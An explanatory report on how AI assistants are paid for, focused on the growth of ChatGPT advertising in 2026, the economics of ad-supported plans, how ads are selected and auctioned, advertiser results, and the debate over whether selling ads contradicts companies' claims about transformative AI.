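# Advertising and entertainment as the business model for advanced AI assistants, and whether it fits the claim that AI will transform the world

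## How AI assistants are paid for, and what their makers claim

An AI assistant is a product that lets people converse with a general-purpose AI model to get answers or have tasks done. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best known. The leaders of this work at all three companies expect AI to rival human intellect, some within a few years and others within a decade or so. Yet OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026, and in September 2025 both OpenAI and Meta launched feeds of short AI-generated videos. Observers disagree about whether a company that really expected to transform the economy would have reason to do either.

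### Four sources of revenue

Each answer from an AI assistant costs its maker money because producing it takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Companies recover the cost through subscriptions, sales to businesses and developers, advertising, and commissions on purchases.

Subscriptions are the simplest of these. A user pays a fixed monthly price for higher limits and better models. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a private-company research firm, lists ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month and ChatGPT Pro at $100, $200 or $500, depending on how much use the buyer wants. The cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, by the programmer Willison (2026), notes that OpenAI launched Go there on January 16, 2026, the same day it announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT. Most people pay nothing.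 At the end of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) counted more than 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. The rest used the free tier or an account that an employer or school paid for.

Businesses buy assistants by the seat, much as they buy other office software, and pay extra when their staff use more than the seat includes. Developers who want to put a model inside their own products use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. They pay by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word, so revenue from them rises with the amount of work the model does. In October 2026, according to Sacra, OpenAI charged $2 for every million tokens a developer sent to its GPT-6.1 Sol model and $10 for every million tokens the model produced. A job that sent ten million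 tokens and got back one million therefore cost $30. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the business side made up more than 40% of its revenue, and Sacra put the share above half in a profile current to November.

With advertising, the user sees a sponsored message beside the assistant's answer, and the advertiser pays for the display, for a click, or for a result such as a sale. OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence over the answer.

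A commission also comes from a third party, but only when the user buys something. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase. According to Sacra, users can currently order from some shops, such as the grocery service Instacart, without leaving the conversation. Commissions seem to bring in little money so far. In January, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, described commerce and advertising together as ways to earn money when a user is close to a decision. But when OpenAI listed the pillars of its business in August, it included advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and APIs, but not commissions.

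Friar also expected kinds of revenue that OpenAI was still only planning in 2026. She wrote that as AI moves into drug discovery, energy and finance, OpenAI could license its technology or charge according to outcomes, and so take a share of the value its models create. Revenue of this kind is closer to what one would expect from a company about to remake the economy.

### Which assistants carry advertising

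OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, with logged-in adults in the United States on the free and Go tiers (*Nous testons les publicités dans ChatGPT*, 2026). According to its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the programme has since widened and now includes some people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Free users can opt out of ads entirely, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

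The table compares ChatGPT with its rivals. The first row gives OpenAI's position in October 2026, and the other rows list decisions and announcements on the dates shown. Several of these companies have changed their policies before, so older entries don't reliably show what their policies are in December 2026.

| Product | Date | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | October 2026 | Ads below answers on the free tier and Go, and a test of ads during image generation. No ads on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu, or for accounts that the company identifies as belonging to minors (OpenAI) |
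| Google's AI search | October 2024, May 2025 | Google introduced ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in the United States in 2024. In 2025 it announced tests in AI Mode, its conversational search |
| Gemini app | January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for ads in the app |
| Microsoft Copilot | March 2023 | Microsoft said it was exploring ads in Bing Chat, which already carried some and which it renamed Copilot that November |
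| Meta AI | December 2025 | Meta began using people's conversations with the assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, with exceptions for some regions |
| Grok | August 2025 | Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay for placement in Grok's answers |
| Amazon's Rufus and Alexa+ | 2024, July 2025 | Amazon brought ads to Rufus, its shopping assistant, in 2024. In 2025 its chief executive told investors he saw room for them in Alexa+ |
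| Perplexity | November 2024, February 2026 | The company began selling sponsored follow-up questions in 2024. By early 2026 its executives said they were phasing ads out |
| Claude | February 2026 | Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads |

The differences partly reflect the companies' older businesses. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all sold advertising long before they had assistants, and each could extend its existing ad system to its assistant. Meta's change in December 2025 used conversations with its assistant to improve the targeting of ads elsewhere, so it required no ads in the assistant itself. OpenAI had no advertising business and built one from scratch, which is why most of the argument about motives concerns OpenAI.

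### How fast ChatGPT advertising has grown

Nearly every published figure for this business is a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $10 million in a month has a run rate of $120 million, whatever its revenue in other months. When a business is growing quickly, its run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past twelve months.

OpenAI reported on March 31, 2026 that its advertising pilot had passed a run rate of $100 million in under six weeks. It was then selling ads only in the United States and had just announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In April it introduced a self-service tool for buying ads and cost-per-click pricing, under which the advertiser pays only when a user clicks, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). On August 31 OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to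 AI* (2026) that the run rate had reached $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers and availability in more than 40 countries.

ChatGPT advertising continued to expand through the autumn. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August. Its country counts are less reliable, because it gives 63 countries in September and 83 after the expansion, but adding 26 countries to 63 would make 89.

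The newest figures are from early December, when Friar spoke at an industry event. She said the business was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Retailers compete hard for attention on that day, and EconoTimes is right to ask whether the pace could last. If the $3 billion is Cyber Monday's revenue multiplied by 365, the business sold about $8.2 million of advertising that day, compared with about $5.5 million on an ordinary day at the $2 billion pace. The $2 billion figure is the better guide to the size of the business.

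The latest figure for OpenAI's total revenue is a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November. It comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of December 3, 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports the *Journal*'s findings that the total had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below what the company had expected. A Korean account by 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, attributes the 20% figure to a single source and reports that OpenAI cited the $3 billion figure for advertising in its response.

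Comparing the two series gives advertising's share of the business.

| Date in 2026 | Advertising run rate | Total run rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | $0.1 billion | about $24 billion | 0.4% |
| August | $1 billion | about $40 billion | 2.5% |
| November, before the holidays | about $2 billion | about $50 billion | 4% |

The March total is twelve times the $2 billion a month that OpenAI reported then. The August total comes from Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Using the Cyber Monday figure would raise the last share to 6%, but that would compare a peak in one part of the business with an ordinary pace for the whole business.

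These shares are approximate, partly because OpenAI's method is unclear. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that the company adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage fees based on recent use. OpenAI declined to comment when Forlini asked how it calculates the number. Actual revenue is lower than the run rate. Sacra gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second, and EconoTimes cites a company projection of about $35 billion for the year.

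OpenAI has not published its advertising revenue for 2026, but the run rates allow a rough estimate. Linear interpolation between them, assuming a December run rate between $2 billion and $3 billion, gives $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion for the calendar year, or about 2.5% of the projected total. That would be well short of OpenAI's target. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), investors were told in the spring to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, as a first step towards far larger sums by 2030. At the end of August, EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliot concluded that the target was almost impossible to reach.

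Advertising is the fastest-growing part of OpenAI's revenue for which figures exist, but it is still small. It does not come close to paying for the company's research. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter at $13.5 billion, while advertising's $2 billion run rate brings in about $0.5 billion a quarter. A company can also reach revenue on OpenAI's scale without ads. Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, after revenue of about $10 billion in all of 2025. Both companies' totals are in the tens of billions, though they are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud providers and OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

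### What the companies say they are building

The companies' predictions, and the debate about them, often refer to transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, popularised a definition along these lines in 2016. The definition depends only on a system's effects, so AI could qualify without reasoning like a person. Even a perfect imitation of a human mind would not qualify if it were too expensive for anyone to use.

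Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but companies define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At Davos, Hassabis defined AGI more strictly, as a system with every cognitive capability humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). A system that could do most office jobs but never originate a deep scientific idea might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Hassabis's. Two executives can therefore give different dates for AGI while expecting much the same machines.

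OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company says advertising serves this mission because it pays for free access. In its March 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI reported that advertising had reached a run rate of $100 million, and also compared the money going into AI with the capital that built electricity, highways and the internet.

The leaders' predictions vary a good deal in boldness:

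- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Kahn also has Amodei predicting that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. In May 2025 Amodei had made a narrower forecast, about entry-level white-collar jobs.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems able to reach novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the physical world. By January 2026, in Kahn's paraphrase, Altman's view was that AI was already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined.
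- Hassabis said at Davos that the systems of the day were "nowhere near" AGI, gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and thought one or two further breakthroughs might be necessary.

Amodei's prediction about software developers comes due in January 2027, so readers can soon check it. Most of the other predictions are less definite.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that ads in ChatGPT show the talk of transformation to be hype could mean that the claims about AI are false, that AI companies' leaders do not believe them, or that selling ads makes no sense if they are true. Each of these charges needs different evidence.

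Whether the claims are true depends on what AI systems can do, how fast they improve and how quickly the economy adopts them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who left Meta in November 2025, argued at Davos that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's assistants, will never reach human-level intelligence. His argument is about the technology, so whether ChatGPT carries ads has no bearing on it. OpenAI's revenue mix is at most indirect evidence, and only to the extent that its executives know something about their models that outsiders do not.

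What a company chooses to sell may indicate whether its leaders believe their own predictions, though their sincerity would not show that the predictions are correct. Someone who gives AGI an even chance within the decade, as Hassabis does, has to plan for years without it. Someone who expects it next year has less reason to start a business that takes several years to mature. The companies' choices so far fit no simple rule. Anthropic, whose chief executive gave the most dramatic near-term dates at Davos, has promised to keep ads out of Claude, while Hassabis, the most cautious of the three leaders, works for one of the largest sellers of advertising. OpenAI combines bold predictions with a new advertising business. Three companies are too few to establish a connection between predictions and advertising either way, especially when their older businesses explain so much of the difference.

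Advertising may not suit a world in which the companies' claims about AI come true. It works because people have money to spend and choose for themselves what to buy. If AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps on a person's behalf, did most of the shopping, or if half of white-collar workers lost their jobs, advertisers might have much less reason to pay for a place beside a chatbot's answer. A company could fully believe its predictions and still have chosen a source of income that those predictions undermine. Advertising could also pay well for several years and then decline, in which case choosing it would be a mistake only if the company had counted on it for longer.

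## Why an assistant's maker sells advertising, and how the ads are chosen

A web page costs almost nothing to serve once written, so a newspaper or social network can give its pages away and get by on a little advertising revenue per view. But an AI assistant uses compute to compose each answer afresh. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that a query to a generative AI service costs up to ten times as much as an ordinary web search. An assistant's heaviest free users therefore cost its maker the most, while a website usually earns the most from its heaviest users. Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence*, a report from an investment firm, puts the unpaid share of consumer AI use at 97%.

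### What a free user brings in and costs

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October. The $2 billion advertising run rate from before the holidays is roughly $1.70 per user per year. An American Go subscriber pays $8 a month, or $96 a year, which is as much as ads bring in from nearly sixty average users. Revenue from 21 million such subscribers would match the entire advertising run rate.

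The 1.2 billion includes minors, people in countries where OpenAI does not yet sell advertising, and paying users, most of whom see no ads. Revenue per person who sees ads must therefore be higher than $1.70. Leaving out the 50 million subscribers OpenAI counted in March raises the figure only to about $1.74. Geography probably matters more, because American users have seen ads since February, but self-service buying reached India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa only at the end of August.

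There seems to be no reliable public estimate of the cost of serving a free user, but OpenAI's prices for developers give a rough idea. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a question with 1,000 tokens of context and a 500-token answer costs 0.7 cents. At that price, $1.70 a year pays for about 240 exchanges, or fewer than five a week. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, and free users may get a smaller model, so $1.70 could cover considerably more exchanges.

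A cruder calculation divides the company's total computing costs by its number of users. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an estimate of more than $9 billion for computing costs in 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. That is about $11 per user for the year, but it overstates the cost of a typical free user because paying customers and developers account for part of the total. Advertising probably does not yet cover the cost of someone who uses the free tier every day, though it may well cover the cost of someone who asks a question or two a week.

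OpenAI had a very large free tier before it had any ads, so it had to choose between earning something from those users and earning nothing. Showing an ad costs little compared with writing an answer, so even $1.70 per user is worth having if the ads do not drive people away or change how many subscribe.

### Why a better free tier can cost the company money

Economists call it price discrimination when a seller collects different amounts from different customers for much the same product. A subscription alone does this badly, because someone who would pay $3 a month for ChatGPT, but not $8, brings in nothing. Advertising lets the company earn money from that person without cutting the price for everyone else, but people who would pay the full price can also use the free version.

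Suppose an assistant has 100 users and no compute costs. Ten users would pay up to $20 a month for the premium version, and the other 90 would pay nothing. If the company sells only premium, it collects $200 a month. If it adds a free version worth $12 a month to each of the ten paying users, it can charge them at most $8 for premium, because at any higher price they would be better off with the free version. Subscription revenue then falls to $80, and ads would have to bring in $1.33 a month from each of the 90 free users to make up the loss. If the free version were worth only $4 to the paying users, the company could charge $16 for premium, and ads would need to bring in only 44 cents per free user.

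The company therefore has a reason to limit the quality of its free version even when improving it would cost nothing. Ads can help do this by making the free version less attractive to people who can afford to avoid them.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a general version of this problem. A platform with no competitors offers a menu of plans. For each plan, it chooses a subscription price T, an advertising intensity α from 0 (no ads) to 1 (the maximum), and a quality q, which it can raise with a better model, more reasoning or higher usage limits. Users differ in their type θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value each unit of quality. The platform knows the distribution of types but not any one person's type, so it has to design plans that lead users to sort themselves by type.

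Improving an assistant takes compute, and each further improvement takes more than the last. Ads bring in more revenue when the service is better, but they also reduce the quality users experience. This can happen even if ads never affect an answer, because users may trust the assistant less or tell it less about themselves. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once advertising arrived.

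The central quantity in the model is what economists call the virtual value of a user:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of users whose type is θ or lower, and f(θ) is the density of users at θ, or how concentrated they are around that point. The first term is what a user of type θ would pay for one more unit of quality. The second is what the platform loses by offering that unit, because improving the cheaper plan reduces what everyone with a higher type will pay for the expensive one.

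If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to v(θ) = 2θ − 1. A user of type 0.4 would pay 0.4 for a unit of quality, but the platform would lose 0.6 from the 60% of users with higher types, so the virtual value is −0.2. A platform funded only by subscriptions would offer nothing useful to this user or anyone else below 0.5. But if each unit of quality given to this user also raised ad revenue by 0.3, the platform would gain from providing at least a little.

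Ji and colleagues call this effect ad-funded quality democratization. It resembles OpenAI's argument that ads pay for wider access, but in the model some users at the bottom gain while those on middle and premium plans lose. The middle plans, which carry some ads, become worse than they would be without advertising. Premium users then have a weaker alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

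ChatGPT's menu looks somewhat like this one, with ads on the free tier and Go, and none on Plus. But the predicted price rise had not happened by November 2026, when Plus still cost $20 a month, the same as before ads arrived. Competition may be one reason. ChatGPT users who dislike the terms can switch to Gemini or Claude, a possibility the model leaves out. OpenAI also ran a generous free service for years before it sold any ads, whereas the model's subscription-only platform gives its least eager users nothing.

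The paper also examines a cap on advertising that a regulator might impose. A moderate cap can leave consumers better off than either a ban or no limit. It makes the cheaper plans more useful, so the platform has to offer premium users a better deal. A ban also eliminates ad clutter, but it takes away the revenue that made it worthwhile to serve the least eager users.

When compute gets cheaper, the platform improves its service and shows fewer ads to people on partly ad-funded plans, because each ad now spoils a better service. Total advertising revenue can still rise if the improvement makes each remaining ad worth more. For instance, sixty ads at 8 cents bring in $4.80, while a hundred ads at 4 cents bring in $4. If better quality raises advertising revenue enough, every plan ends up with the same top quality and the maximum number of ads, and the platform can no longer charge different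 prices for the plans.

Much depends on the assumption that a better assistant makes its ads more valuable. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that existing studies do not measure this directly. The assumption is plausible, since a model that interprets requests more accurately can also match ads to them better, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla studied the same choice in four experiments with 1,063 participants in total, published in July 2026. They tested how people respond when a plan with ads appears between a limited free plan and a full subscription. They expected a compromise effect, people's tendency to pick the middle option when the others look extreme. When there was one ad-supported plan, both free users and subscribers were inclined to switch to it. When there were two, one free with ads and one with a low fee and fewer ads, free users still wanted to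 move up, but subscribers tended to keep their current plan. The proposed explanation is that comparing more plans takes more effort, so subscribers prefer to keep what they have.

In these experiments, longer ads led to more engagement with the search task than shorter ones, while text, images and video did about equally well. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla suggest that short ads briefly irritate people without offering anything of substance.

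The experiments tested intentions and immediate reactions, so they cannot show how many people would cancel a subscription. Their ad-supported plans also offered the latest model without restrictions, whereas OpenAI put ads on a free tier that kept its limits, which gives a Plus subscriber much less reason to downgrade.

### How ChatGPT picks an ad

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they work from a small flat, have a sore back, and want a standing desk for under $300 by Friday. In a search engine, the same person might type only "standing desk", which could equally come from a student writing about office design. The conversation gives a budget, a deadline and a reason to buy, and if the user then asks which of two desks is sturdier, it also shows that a purchase is close. OpenAI tells advertisers that people explain to ChatGPT what they want, what matters to them and what constraints they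 face.

OpenAI described in October 2026 how its system turns such a conversation into an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
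2. It looks for ads whose embeddings lie close to those of the conversation. An ad for a "compact sit-stand workstation" can match even though the user never typed those words.
3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates from among the possibilities.
4. Separate checks test each candidate's eligibility, its relevance and how likely users are to engage with it. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, spread each campaign's budget over time and remove duplicates.
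5. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
6. A last check drops any ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes the language model as an orchestrator, which calls on other tools, including the auction, to complete a task. The model interprets several turns of a conversation together, so a budget the user mentioned five messages ago can still affect the choice of ad.

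The system that writes the answer uses separate models and code from the system that chooses the ads, so a fault in the ad system does not delay the reply. Researchers have designed auctions that place ads inside the text of an answer, but ChatGPT's ads appear outside it.

OpenAI's auction takes into account an ad's relevance as well as the advertiser's bid. The company calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, though its guide for advertisers does not give the exact formula. Search advertising auctions usually rank ads by multiplying each bid by the ad's predicted click rate. Suppose one desk company bids $5 a click and its ad has a predicted click rate of 1%, while another bids $3 and its ad has a predicted rate of 2%. The first ad scores 5 cents per view and the second 6 cents, so the second company wins despite its lower bid. It then pays only as much as it needs to stay ahead,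 which is 5 cents divided by 2%, or $2.50 a click. Because the winner's own bid does not set the price, neither company gains by bidding less than a click is worth to it.

Advertisers have less control in ChatGPT than in search. They can supply "context hints" describing relevant conversations or topics, but these are not keywords that guarantee a match, and advertisers cannot choose particular conversations. OpenAI's system makes every delivery decision, even when an outside agency buys the ad, according to the company's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. The quality of the match therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's models, which sometimes make poor matches. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, reported ads on irrelevant topics in a study of the system, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

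### From paying for views to paying for clicks and sales

Early advertisers paid for each impression, which is one appearance of an ad on a user's screen. Impressions are usually priced by the thousand (CPM). Under this pricing, the advertiser carries the whole risk that nobody responds. OpenAI has since added cost-per-click pricing, which moves part of that risk to OpenAI because it earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks.

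Advertisers can now also have the system aim for conversions, which are results such as a purchase or a sign-up. In the version that OpenAI's guide describes most fully, the system looks for users who are likely to convert as well as click, but advertisers still pay for clicks, even if none leads to a conversion. By the end of August 2026, click-based and outcome-based bidding together accounted for most campaigns.

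Because of this change, OpenAI has a stronger reason to predict what users will do next, and it needs data about what they do after they leave ChatGPT. Advertisers supply that data through a pixel, a piece of code on their website that reports visits and purchases, or through a direct connection between their servers and OpenAI's. Without this data, OpenAI could tell which ads attract clicks but not which lead to sales.

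The change and the self-service tool also opened the market to smaller firms, which rarely have money to spend just to be seen. By August, small and medium-sized businesses made up what OpenAI called a material share of its advertising.

OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $4 a click and a click rate of 1%, each ad shown earns 4 cents. That would pay for five or six answers at the developer prices above, so an ad beside every sixth answer might cover the compute costs for all of them. At the same 4 cents, annual revenue of $1.70 per user corresponds to about 42 ads, or fewer than one a week. People who use ChatGPT often in countries where ads have run for months will see many more. The average still suggests that the ad load, the amount of advertising a user sees for a given amount of use, is light compared with search or social media.

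OpenAI could therefore earn more by showing more ads or by making each one worth more, and it is trying both. For example, it shows ads during image generation, when the user would be waiting anyway.

### What advertisers say about the results

For the first few months, advertisers' main complaint was that OpenAI hardly showed their ads. Scanlon (2026) reported in the Digiday article *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves, the doubts it created* that one advertiser managed to spend only $2,500 of a $250,000 commitment in four weeks. By late May, four of the seven advertising executives who spoke to the trade publication were seeing more of their ads appear and spending more as a result.

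By November the shortage of ad space had become a surplus. OpenAI signed deals to fill unused space in ChatGPT with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software lets advertisers place ads across many websites, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. The space may have gone unsold because demand was weak, or only because OpenAI introduced ads in new countries faster than it found advertisers for them.

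Click rates have been low compared with search.

| Advertiser | Reported in | Click rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client of the research firm Adthena | March 2026 | 0.91% | Google search ads in the same sector averaged 6.4% |
| SE Ranking | 2026 | 1.30% of more than 97,000 impressions | Very few sign-ups |
| A client of the agency GrowthLine | August 2026 | 0.7% of more than 46,000 impressions | One sales lead, for $2,550 |

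The Adthena figures come from Campaign Asia's *'Still finding its feet'*, and the GrowthLine figures come from Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026). The comparison with Google is a little unfair, because search ads often appear above the results, while ChatGPT's ads appear below an answer that may already be all the user needs. A low click rate also matters less to advertisers who pay only for clicks.

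Advertisers worry more about the lack of sales after people click. GrowthLine's principals told Localogy that visitors from ChatGPT left quickly and bought little. Peter Jaffray, who runs a Canadian agency, spent $415 on three campaigns and found no interested buyer, as MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* reported. Nicholas Verity, whose company finds sales leads for other businesses, got clicks but no conversions and stopped advertising. He suspected that the measurements might be wrong, according to TechCentral.ie's *ChatGPT ads are still generating little revenue*.

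These tests are too small to prove much. GrowthLine's client paid for 314 clicks, and a campaign that averages three leads will bring in one or none about a fifth of the time. Jaffray's ads appeared nearly 9,000 times, which would bring roughly 60 to 120 visitors at the click rates in the table. Some of these campaigns also probably ran without geographic targeting, custom audiences and OpenAI's conversion tools, which were introduced only in August.

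Most of the favourable reports come from companies with something to sell, which weakens them as evidence. OpenAI's examples include an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline* describes a software company for which more than 70% of ad clicks became visits to its website. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* notes that Criteo, an advertising-technology firm that helps businesses buy ChatGPT ads, also reports good conversion rates for traffic from AI assistants. Digiday's anonymous executives had less reason to flatter OpenAI, and some said that the ads did better than expected once they ran.

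Who sees the ads may explain part of the disagreement. SE Ranking was trying to reach marketing agencies and technical specialists, and it suspected that many of them never saw its ads because they use paid plans. A company that sells an ad-free plan removes many of the people with the most money to spend and the most use for professional software from the audience for its ads. This matters less to an online shop selling household goods than to a firm selling tools to businesses.

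Revenue has still grown quickly. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate only days after agencies had complained publicly about poor results. Revenue can grow despite poor results if new advertisers arrive faster than disappointed ones leave. With more than 100,000 advertisers in October and a run rate of about $2 billion in November, the average advertiser was spending around $20,000 a year, and trial budgets could make up much of that. The share of advertisers who return after a first campaign would better indicate whether the ads work than revenue does, but OpenAI's August announcement does not include it.

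## The view that ads and entertainment show the companies do not believe their claims

Critics were making this argument four months before ChatGPT carried ads. In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns a written description into a short video, and an app called Sora that showed the videos in a feed much like TikTok's. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, published that October, the computer scientist Cal Newport was struck that OpenAI had released the app at all, and thought it hardly mattered whether it lasted.

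Newport contrasted the app with how people had been talking about AI. Altman had compared releasing GPT-5 to testing the first atomic bomb, and many commentators believed Amodei's warning that AI might soon automate half of white-collar jobs. Newport argued that a company that still expected its technology to run much of the economy "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck" from ads beside fake videos of historical figures wrestling. Newport added that such a company wouldn't be thinking about offering erotica to adults either, as Altman had just suggested OpenAI might. Newport concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on what it hoped would be the most consequential invention in modern history, then realised that the result was not powerful enough to transform the world on its own.

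OpenAI was not yet selling ads when Newport wrote this, so he was partly predicting what it would do. He was right that ads were coming, but they came to ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, around the time PetaPixel published *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI's Juvenile Culture* (2026). The forecast about white-collar jobs is also weak evidence for his argument, because Amodei's own company has rejected ads. Newport has better evidence in Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, which predicted that software able to think and learn would do more and more of people's work.

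### The argument step by step

Newport did not write out his premises, but his reasoning and that of other critics goes roughly like this:

1. Transformative AI would be worth far more than any advertising business.
2. Staff, compute and public trust that a company spends on ads and entertainment are not available for reaching transformative AI.
3. A company that expected transformative AI soon would therefore not spend them that way.
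4. The companies do spend them that way.
5. So they do not expect transformative AI soon.

If premises 3 and 4 are true, the conclusion follows. Premise 4 is clearly true of OpenAI but not of Anthropic, so most of the disagreement is about the first three premises.

### What AGI was supposed to earn

Hank Green, a science communicator with a large online following, argued mainly that ads would earn OpenAI far less than replacing workers would. In an October 2025 video reported in The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty*, he said that if OpenAI's business model is advertising, "then it's nothing". He said the model was supposed to be that 40% of people would lose their jobs and OpenAI would do the work at a fraction of the cost. Green had also noticed that ChatGPT was starting to produce feeds unprompted, and he took this as preparation for ads.

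OpenAI's early plans support Green's reading. In a 2019 interview quoted in Levine's *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (2025), Altman admitted that the company had no idea how it would ever make money. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman said he meant it. *Generative AI Business Models* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accepts his explanation that OpenAI's leaders had no business model at first because they believed AGI would bring profits.

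Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, summarised OpenAI's plan as "We will create God and then ask it for money." By October 2025 the company seemed to be getting into advertising, commissions on shopping links and porn. In *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (2025), Levine recalled joking that these were just the ideas a language model trained on the internet would come up with.

OpenAI has given up on waiting for AGI before earning money. This may be because reaching AGI has turned out to be very expensive, not because its leaders expect less from it. According to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026), the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure over the next decade and expected to lose $143 billion before turning a profit around 2029. It has to pay these costs whether or not AGI later brings in far more money.

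The first premise could also fail because the gains from AI might go to someone other than the companies that make it. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, an early 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on or worry about AI, raises the possibility that superintelligence will be a commodity. Its author estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind the best ones, and thinks it more likely than not that in 2028 they will be using an older open-source model instead of paying for the latest one. If superintelligence does become a commodity, AI could transform the economy while competition kept its makers' profits modest, and an advertising business might be worth having.

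### What ads and entertainment take away

Green also asked whether this was really what OpenAI was spending its money and time on, as quoted in Tubefilter's *MrBeast is anxious about Sora taking his watch time* (2025). *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas*, a question on LessWrong, makes the point more precisely. It asks why the company was spending "manpower, compute, and management focus" on products like Sora and Atlas, a web browser with OpenAI's AI built in, when it could use those resources to race towards more powerful AI.

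The questioner suggested six possible reasons, and only one of them was that AI progress was slowing. Investors might want more revenue, or might not fully believe in AGI. The products might supply training data, give OpenAI something to build with its own coding assistant, or keep employees happy. The last suggestion, that OpenAI may be short of AI researchers, weakens the second premise most. In that case OpenAI can hire other developers to make products without slowing research, and the computing capacity it builds for those products will be available when the researchers need it.

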